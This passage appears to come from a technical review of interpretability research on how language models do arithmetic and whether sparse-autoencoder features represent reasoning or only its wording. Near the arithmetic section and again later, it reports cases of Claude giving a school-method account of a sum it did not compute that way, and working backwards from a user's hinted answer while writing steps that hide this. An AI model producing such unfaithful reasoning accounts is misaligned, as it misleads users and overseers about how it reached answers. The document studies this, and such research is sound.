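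Nikankin and colleagues found evidence that language models do arithmetic with what they call a *bag of heuristics*, many independent rough rules that each add a little support for some answers, with no general procedure behind them. Unlike most of the studies discussed so far, theirs analyzed the individual inner neurons of the MLPs instead of using an SAE.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

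The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without giving them extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. They kept only prompts whose answer was also a single token, so the model had to produce all the answer's digits at once.

To find the components involved, they measured the indirect effect of replacing one component's activation on a prompt such as 226 − 68 with its value on an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17. If *r* is the first answer (158) and *r*′ the second (38), the effect of the replacement is

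$$E(r,r') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

where *P* and *P*\* are the model's probabilities before and after. The effect is large if the replacement makes the correct answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely.

In Llama3-8B, the first MLP adds detail to each number separately. For example, one of its neurons is active on numbers above 100, and another on numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads that matter for all four operators then each copy one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

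This circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96, so it preserves almost all of the model's performance. Faithfulness here is the correct answer's *logit* (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) divided by the highest logit of any answer. This measure is a little generous, because a circuit can score well even when it gives a wrong answer a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

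In the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, or 3,200 in total for each operator. On average, the neurons shared by two operators make up 54% of their combined set. Nikankin and colleagues consider this overlap low and analyse each operator separately, but if the two sets are the same size, each operator shares about 70% of its neurons with the other.

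### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, in which each neuron's activation *h<sub>n</sub>* multiplies a fixed output direction **v**<sub>n</sub>. If **u**<sub>r</sub> is the direction that the model uses to score the answer *r*, the neuron's direct contribution to that answer's logit is, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$\Delta_n(r) = h_n\,(\mathbf{v}_n\cdot\mathbf{u}_r)$$

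Each neuron responds to a pattern of numbers and makes a set of answers more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call the subtraction neuron for results between 150 and 180 a *direct* heuristic, because it promotes the answers themselves. An *indirect* heuristic responds to one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even. The prompt 226 − 68 meets that condition, but an even first number doesn't favour any answer unless the model also uses the second. Such neurons often pass information to later layers instead of promoting results themselves.

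The researchers sorted the heuristics into five types:

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template | The hundreds digit is 1 and the units digit is 2 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 68 − 68, which favours 0 |
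| Multi-result (division only) | The result is in a small set | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A toy version shows how such rules can single out one number. Suppose that four direct heuristics are active on 226 − 68. They favour results between 150 and 180, even results, results that leave 3 when divided by 5, and results that leave 5 when divided by 9. (The first is the real neuron, and the other three are illustrations of the modulo type.) Each adds the same amount to every answer that fits:

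| Answer | 150 to 180 | Even | Leaves 3 (÷ 5) | Leaves 5 (÷ 9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 68 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 satisfies all four heuristics. If each heuristic adds 1 to the logit, 158 is about 2.7 times as likely as 168, and if each adds 3, it is about 20 times as likely. The calculation has no step like borrowing a ten, as a child would do on paper.

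To match real neurons to heuristics, the researchers listed the *k* prompts that satisfy a heuristic *H* and the *k* prompts on which the neuron responded most strongly, and measured the overlap:

$$\text{score}(n,H) = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(n)\cap H\,|}{k}$$

For direct heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues ranked the prompts by the neuron's contribution to the correct answer instead of by its activation alone. They counted a score of 0.6 or more as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one heuristic. But this threshold is much easier to meet for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignored both parity and remainders would still score about 0.5 on that heuristic, but only about 0.11 on a heuristic for a particular remainder after division by 9. The researchers also chose the heuristic types by looking at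 the neurons, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

### Removing the heuristics

The researchers ran two ablation tests to check whether the labels predict what the neurons do. In the first, they set every neuron of one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. They say it did not fall further because some neurons miss prompts they should respond to, and because other heuristics also support the answer to each prompt.

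In the second test, the researchers worked out which heuristics applied to a given prompt and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy dropped far more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that did not apply. This happened in all four models, most strongly in the two Llama models.

These tests are good evidence that the neurons promote the answers their labels describe, but weaker evidence that the neurons work independently of one another. If a model followed a general procedure whose last stage used neurons tuned to particular results, removing the neurons tuned to 158 would still damage its answer to 226 − 68.

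### Training history and mistakes

Nikankin and colleagues also examined 13 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000, to check whether the heuristics replace an earlier method during training. The heuristics in the final model appeared gradually. In each version, the neurons that kept their heuristic to the end supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics tied to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero in every version, so the researchers saw no sign of a different method that was later replaced.

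However, Pythia is a weak subject for this test because it answered only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly, and the researchers tested only prompts that it got right. A model that became reliable at arithmetic could develop differently during training.

Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly. To explain its mistakes, the researchers compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it did not. The failed prompts had more neurons with matching heuristics on average, so a shortage of applicable heuristics did not explain the errors. However, the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts. Some neurons may not respond where they should, or may add too little support for the correct answer. Because the difference was small and the sample had only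 100 prompts, this is a partial explanation at best.

### The same neurons in words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. They gave three base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B) each problem in symbols, as a short story and as Python code. They searched for the important neurons in each format separately, then compared the lists. The lists overlapped most when they contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists included more neurons that mattered in only one format.

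Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplications written in Python, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To see why accuracy varied with the format, the researchers took problems that the model had solved in words or code but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

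Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that failures come from how active its neurons are. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The copied activations came from neurons that help write the answer, in a run where the answer was right, so copying them could correct a mistake wherever it arose, even if the model had earlier failed to pass on one of the numbers. The result does fit the earlier finding that, on failed prompts, relevant heuristics activate but give the correct answer too little support.

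The neurons' roles were similar across formats but often not identical. A neuron can belong to several families of heuristics. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with 20–25% for the other operators.

### Numbers as positions on a clock

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides explanations of arithmetic in language models into those based on algorithms and those based on heuristics. The most detailed algorithmic account begins with *Fourier features*, parts of a number's representation that repeat at regular intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) presents evidence that models use these features to add. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but consider the features part of a more complex mechanism, partly because the 2024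 paper studied models with extra training on arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without such training. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activations for a number *a* as

$$\mathbf{h}_a = C\,\mathbf{B}(a)^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{B}(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T=2,5,10,100}$$

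The list **B**(*a*) has nine entries, one for the number itself and two for each period *T*. The matrix *C*, which they fitted to the activations, turns these entries into an activation vector. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix.

They propose that models add by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. On a face with 10 positions, each step is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the 6 in 36 turns the hand to 216 degrees, and the 9 in 59 turns it another 324. The total, 540 degrees, is the same position as 180 degrees, which represents 5, the last digit of the sum. On a face with 100 positions, the same sum ends at 342 degrees, which represents 95.

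Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the second face, though it would be enough by itself if the model could read it exactly. The first face separates neighbours by 36 degrees but cannot distinguish 95 from 85. Using both makes the answer much easier to read, and the straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9–14. MLPs 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19–27 turn it into an answer. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, and the helix's approximation of them raised it by up to 7.21. An approximation that used the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and assumed nothing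 about their shape, raised it by up to 6.13.

The central step is missing from this account. A model could build the helix for a sum using the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They allow that rotation may be one of several methods that a model combines. For some other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix was a worse approximation than the nine unconstrained directions.

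### Two paths for 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. It runs through features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and leads to a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path works out the last digit, mainly through a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

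The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, but it applies in varied kinds of text, including text with no explicit arithmetic. For instance, it is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes began around 1960, and adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

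When asked how it had reached 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph contained no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them in a single step. A developer who suspects that a model is using the wrong method therefore can't rely on the model's description of what it did.

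### Separate neurons for each digit

A third account is that different groups of neurons handle different digits of the answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on the units, tens or hundreds digits of a three-digit sum. To test the units neurons, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from 261 + 512, which equals 773. If the neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573.

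In Llama 3 8B, exchanging the units neurons changed the answer in exactly this way on 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. Answers that mixed the digits in some other way became only slightly more likely. In Llama 3 70B, the success rates were lower, between 15% and 33.5%. The groups of neurons were also much larger than Nikankin and colleagues' sets, and about 60% of a layer's neurons belonged to at least one group.

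Most of these tests used sums without carrying, in which the digits are independent. In another, Baeumel and colleagues inserted units activations from a sum that needs a carry. The last digit usually changed, but the tens digit did not go up by one, so some other part of the model must handle carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* cites research that found attention heads specialised for carries in other models.

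### One mechanism or several?

These accounts overlap more than their names suggest. Take a neuron whose activation follows a wave with period 5:

$$h(a,b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\,(a+b-3)}{5}\Big)$$

Suppose a neuron's activity is a wave with period 5, and it is most active on exactly those sums that leave 3 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would give it a perfect score as a modulo heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the same neuron as reading one circle of the helix. Baeumel and colleagues could put it in their units group, since the last digit of the sum determines the remainder. Similarly, a neuron with period 100 would look like a range heuristic, or like part of Anthropic's path for the rough size of the answer.

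Baeumel and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap among the 20 highest-ranked neurons per layer for each digit. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of larger digit-by-digit circuits, though they describe the check as small and preliminary.

Some neurons do not fit either alternative. For example, one of Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction neurons matches results divisible by 8. The ten numbers it promotes most, such as 192, 384 and 576, are all multiples of 16. No single digit shows whether a number is a multiple of 16, and 16 is not among the periods of the helix. Anthropic's graphs include features for sums that begin with particular digits, which waves do not describe well either. The bag of heuristics can include all of these, but it makes fewer predictions,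 because a flexible enough list of types could describe almost any neuron.

The disagreement is over how the neurons get their tuning. The modulo heuristics would reflect a general procedure if the same neurons multiplied sines and cosines for every pair of numbers, but not if different neurons stored separate rules for separate combinations of numbers. The feature for 6 and 9 suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores separate rules. For GPT-J, the answer depends on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Different models may also use different methods.

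### When do heuristics amount to an algorithm?

Researchers had earlier asked the same question about Othello-GPT, a small network trained on random Othello games to predict legal moves. In Othello, a player captures a straight line of the opponent's pieces by enclosing it between two of their own. Linear probes can recover the state of every square from the network's activations, and altering this internal representation of the board changes the network's predictions to match.

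In 2024, a team studying how the network computes the board state and the legal moves concluded that it probably uses a bag of independent heuristics. Under one rule, if a player moves at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. Later layers correct this when it is wrong. Other neurons detect lines of pieces that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three layers detected 75% of the game's 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

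One objection to this conclusion is that a fast parallel algorithm can look just like a bag of heuristics. Electronic adders have the same appearance. In decimal terms, a carry reaches the hundreds column if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more:

$$c_{\text{hundreds}} = g_{\text{tens}} \lor \big(p_{\text{tens}} \land g_{\text{units}}\big)$$

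Here *g* means that a column's digits add up to at least 10, and *p* means that they add up to exactly 9. In 347 + 456, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds. All the checks can run at once. Anyone inspecting the parts one by one would find only small pattern detectors, but the whole adder is always right.

On this view, a set of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description generates all of them, regardless of how many rules there are or how simple each one is. A later analysis of Othello-GPT described its neurons with rules that each specify how many pieces in a given direction need to be flipped before reaching a square held by the other side. These rules are instances of the game's capturing rule, which makes the network's heuristics look less like an arbitrary collection, but this doesn't prove that the network has learned every instance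 correctly.

The two paths for 36 + 59 can be judged in the same way. Let *s* be the true sum, *ŝ* the rough estimate and *d* the last digit. Numbers that end in *d* are 10 apart, so choosing the one nearest to *ŝ* always gives the right answer if

$$|\hat{s}-s| < 5$$

If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number that fits is 95. An estimate of 89 would give 85. If a model's table of last digits were complete and its estimates were always less than 5 away from the true sum, the two heuristics together would be an exact algorithm for addition, though an unfamiliar one. If some estimates were further away, the model's answers would sometimes be off by 10.

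Llama3-8B's bag of heuristics does not meet this standard, because its neurons miss some of the prompts that their own rules cover. But mistakes alone do not show that a model lacks a general algorithm. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, and they still describe its method as a general algorithm carried out imprecisely. A better test would be whether a rule holds for combinations of numbers that were rare in training.

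### Single steps and long solutions

Almost all of this evidence comes from older models that answer in one step, and most of it depends on how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 must produce "578" as one token, whereas Gemma 2 produces "5", then "7", then "8". Just before Gemma 2 9B produces the first digit, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller group for the tens and none for the units. The model can compute the remaining digits in later steps, which makes each step easier. Nikankin and colleagues say that their own conclusions might not apply to models that produce one digit at a time.

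Writing out intermediate steps extends the same advantage. A model that writes out addition column by column needs only single-digit sums and carries at each step, so it can follow a general procedure even if every step relies on stored rules. But if each step is 97% accurate and errors are independent, all 20 steps of a solution would be correct only 54% of the time, so long solutions need more reliable steps or some way of catching mistakes. Recent systems reason at length and have produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems. The bag of heuristics describes how some models compute a single step, and it doesn't limit what a system can achieve by combining and checking many steps.

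## Can sparse features tell reasoning from the wording of reasoning?

A model that writes out its steps also uses words people say while they think, such as "wait", "but" and "let me check". It could produce these words without the reasoning that usually accompanies them, and a reader can't tell the difference from the text alone. Several research teams have therefore looked for SAE features that represent the reasoning itself.

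Researchers commonly run a model on two collections of text, one with written-out reasoning and one of ordinary text such as web pages. They measure how active each feature is on each collection, rank the features by the difference, and interpret the highest-ranked ones as reasoning features.

This procedure has the same flaw as training on the ambiguous set of biographies. Reasoning and the wording of reasoning nearly always occur together, so a feature that activates only on the word "wait" would rank near the top. The collections may also differ in subject, because much written-out reasoning is about mathematics.

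### Features found near ten words

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used a variant that compares different parts of the same reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers. They listed words that were much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in formal solutions to the same problems, dropped those that are common in books, and picked ten that signal thinking.

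Their ReasonScore is high for a feature that is active around these words and inactive elsewhere. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be the average activation of feature *i* on tokens near one of the words (from two tokens before it to three after), and ν<sub>i</sub> its average on all other tokens. The score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\nu_i}{\sum_j \nu_j}$$

The factor *H<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words, and 0 if it is active near only one. For a feature equally active near two of the words, *H<sub>i</sub>* is 0.30, which shrinks the first term to 43% of its size. The factor penalises features that detect a single word, but a feature that responds to a whole family of similar words can still score well.

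The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features out of about 65,000 and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then tested whether some of these features affect problem solving. While the model worked, they added a feature's decoder direction to its activations, at twice the feature's maximum strength. The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers, followed by the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens:

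| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 12.4 | 93.2% / 3.9 | 50.0% / 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% / 12.0 | 95.0% / 3.6 | 53.0% / 7.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% / 14.1 | 94.0% / 4.7 | 51.0% / 9.0 |
| 4395 | 56.7% / 14.7 | 95.4% / 4.1 | 52.0% / 8.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7% / 11.1 | 93.0% / 3.4 | 46.5% / 6.7 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME 2024, is only four of the 30 problems. The team had also chosen most of the features for this test because they did well in a trial on MATH-500, so some of the gain on MATH-500 is due to selection. In that trial, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by more than two points.

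A feature for the word "wait" could produce similar gains without representing any reasoning. Amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often and so keep working longer, which can improve its answers. This explanation fits feature 16778, which lengthened the reasoning on all three tests, but it fits feature 61104 less well because the reasoning became slightly shorter.

Galichin and colleagues also examined when the 46 features appear. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary text, and then trained it further after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. None of the 46 were present with the reasoning model and ordinary text, and 4% were present with the base model and reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text,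 51% or 60% were present, depending on the order of training.

This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, since an ordinary detector of "wait" should have appeared when the base model read reasoning text. But the combination that produced the features is the one most like the original SAE's training. Fine-tuning could also have changed the direction in which the model represents a word, and the comparison would then miss a feature that existed before fine-tuning.

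### Why a sparsity penalty could favour the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty itself pushes SAEs towards wording. In their simplified model, the activations on a piece of reasoning are

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction **v**<sub>1</sub> represents a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as the word "wait", and *a* is the cue's strength. The random vector **g** represents whatever varies between reasoning texts, including their phrasing and how they divide the problem into steps. It spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1.

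They give the SAE a perfect dictionary *W*, with one feature for each of the *k* directions, and find the feature activations **z** that minimise

$$\|\mathbf{h}-W\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The best solution moves the strength of every direction towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large number and loses little. The varied content consists of many small numbers, most of which disappear. The theorem limits how much of its energy, or squared length, survives on average:

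$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2 \le b^2\,\Psi(u),\qquad \Psi(u)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue keeps 90% of its strength, however many other directions there are. If the varied content spreads over 100 directions, *u* is 1 and Ψ(1) is about 0.48, so at most 48% of the content's energy survives. If it spreads over 900 directions, *u* is 3 and Ψ(3) is about 0.003, so at most 0.3% survives. An exact formula in the proof gives 15% and 0.04%.

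Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. With 20 activations and 10,000 directions, such an SAE preserves at most 4.4% of the varied energy. Unlike feature absorption, this loss comes only from the number of directions.

The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. In the model, the varied content points in a new random direction each time, so no single feature could represent it even without a penalty. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, for example one for checking an earlier step, the theorem would apply to it as it does to the cue, and the SAE would keep it. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem only as motivation, so the evidence on whether such directions exist has to come from their experiments.

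### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

For the experiments, they applied the common procedure to six models. The reasoning texts were solutions to hard maths problems and answers to general questions, and the ordinary text came from The Pile. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation *s<sub>i</sub>*:

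$$d_i=\frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

The 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates for each configuration, meaning a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method.

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Adding three such tokens to a web page doesn't make it reasoning, so a feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, replaced existing words with them, and inserted short phrases or some of the tokens' usual context. They then classified each feature by its strongest response across these variations.

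The table gives the percentages of candidates with a large response (*d* of at least 0.8), a medium one (at least 0.5), a small one (at least 0.2) and none:

| Model and layer | Maths reasoning | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 / 6 / 16 / 55 | 33 / 8 / 15 / 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 / 9 / 18 / 10 | 47 / 13 / 18 / 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 / 12 / 19 / 23 | 25 / 14 / 20 / 41 |
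| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 / 18 / 28 / 17 | 26 / 17 / 24 / 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8 / 9 / 29 / 54 | 6 / 4 / 33 / 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 / 18 / 36 / 44 | 1 / 7 / 35 / 57 |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Including eight more configurations with other models or feature-ranking methods widens the range to 43–96%.

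These totals include some weak effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a text with inserted tokens would activate the feature more than an unaltered text only 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2, and 71% of the time at a *d* of 0.8. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all the responses were small or medium.

The average size of the response is more informative than the number of features that passed a threshold. On the maths data, inserting a few tokens shifted the candidate features in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.91 on average, enough to reproduce the whole original difference of 0.85 between reasoning and ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was 0.28, less than half of the original difference of 0.64.

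A feature that responds to a word may represent more than that word. "Wait" is good evidence that a writer is about to reconsider something, so a feature for reconsidering might reasonably respond to it. But the test shows that wording alone can activate many of the candidates, so the original contrast is poor evidence that they represent reasoning.

### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined the candidates that had not responded, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They showed the language model Gemini 3 Pro the texts and tokens that most activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, to try to activate the feature. It also reworded the reasoning texts without changing their content, to try to keep the feature from activating.

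A false positive was a text without reasoning that activated the feature more than half as strongly as the best reasoning text. A false negative was a paraphrase that activated it less than a twentieth as strongly. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and 236 of Gemini's verdicts were high-confidence. Another 126 tests in further configurations gave the same result. Many features responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

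The standard is strict. If Gemini writes five passages without reasoning in each of ten rounds, and a feature has a 10% chance of wrongly activating on each passage, it has an 89% chance of producing at least three false positives. Features for much simpler concepts might also fail. For example, the "living room" feature that did not activate on the French phrase would fail a paraphrase test that changed the language. It would help to know how many features with an undisputed meaning pass the same search.

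Paraphrasing also causes a problem specific to reasoning, because it can keep the logic of a text but remove the act of reconsidering. For example, a paraphrase might drop "Wait, that can't be right" and present only the corrected argument. A feature for reconsidering should then be inactive, but the test could count this as a failure.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing features one at a time could miss reasoning that a model represents through many features together. Some features might track drawing a consequence and others checking a result, so that only a combination of them would track reasoning in general. The linear probe's success is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since it detected harmful requests better than any single feature did.

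The study also doesn't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. For the DeepSeek model, it used their SAE but ranked the features differently, so its candidates may include few of their 46. A small steering test on Gemma-3-12B gave a very different result from theirs. Amplifying each of the three highest-ranked features left AIME accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The steering may simply have disrupted the model's output, which would reveal little about what the features represent.

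### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

One way to try to tell reasoning from its wording is to compare good reasoning with bad reasoning, since both can contain words such as "wait". Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using data from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and receives a score for each. They collected 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring attempts, trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them, and picked the features that best separated the two groups.

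On the chosen features, the groups formed clear clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. On all 16,384 features, it was 0.005.

The team then checked whether simpler properties of the text could explain the separation. Among the high-scoring attempts, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-scoring ones. All of the high-scoring attempts marked the end of their reasoning, compared with 83% of the others, and their median length was 1,211 words instead of 453. Classifiers that used no SAE gave these results:

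| Information the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, end of reasoning marked, boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. The table supports a somewhat weaker claim, because the figure of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20 and removing the formatting hardly affected the word-based classifier, so the groups also differ in other wording. Still, it would be misleading for a developer to call these features "good reasoning" when a word count can largely detect what they track.

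The clusters may not reflect a stable property of the model. An SAE trained on general text had no features that passed the selection threshold, and its 50 best features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The silhouette score of 0.79 therefore depends on training an SAE on these 2,000 attempts and measuring separation on features chosen to separate them. The team didn't train an SAE on unfiltered attempts, so it can't tell whether filtering the attempts by score mattered. A better test of reasoning quality would compare finished solutions of similar length, half of them right and half wrong.

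### Working backwards from a user's answer

All these searches run a model over finished texts and look for active features, so they don't show how the model chose its next step. Attribution graphs trace this more directly, and they have exposed written reasoning that reads well but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, from Anthropic, describes a case in which Claude worked backwards from an answer hinted at by the user. The problem involved the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate, so it chose intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer. For instance, if the task is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the user suggests 4, the model can write that the cosine is 0.8. The line "5 × 0.8 = 4" is correct arithmetic, but the model got 0.8 from the user's answer, not by calculating the cosine.

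The suggested answer is a spurious cue here, and the written steps hide the model's use of it. The graph can reveal this by tracing the intermediate number back to the hint, without needing a feature that stands for "reasoning". This is one example, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

### Predicting wrong steps from attribution graphs

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow to check many solutions. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier can detect a wrong reasoning step from summary statistics of the step's graph. They replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they computed an attribution graph at the last token and kept the parts that accounted for most of the influence on the output.

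The classifier's inputs include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they are linked, and the model's confidence in its next token, but not what the features mean. The problems were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and school maths word problems from GSM8K. The researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct.

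The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong steps. Each of the first four rows is a graph classifier with different training data:

| | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true-or-false | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best method without graphs | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
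| Linear probe on activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |

When training and test problems were of the same kind, the graph classifier beat every alternative. The best methods without graphs used only the model's output scores, such as its confidence in the most likely token.

The graph classifier would still be hard to use as an alarm because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 120 in 10,000. A threshold that catches 114 of those 120 would also flag about 3,660 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research instrument, not a practical checker, because the graphs take so much computation.

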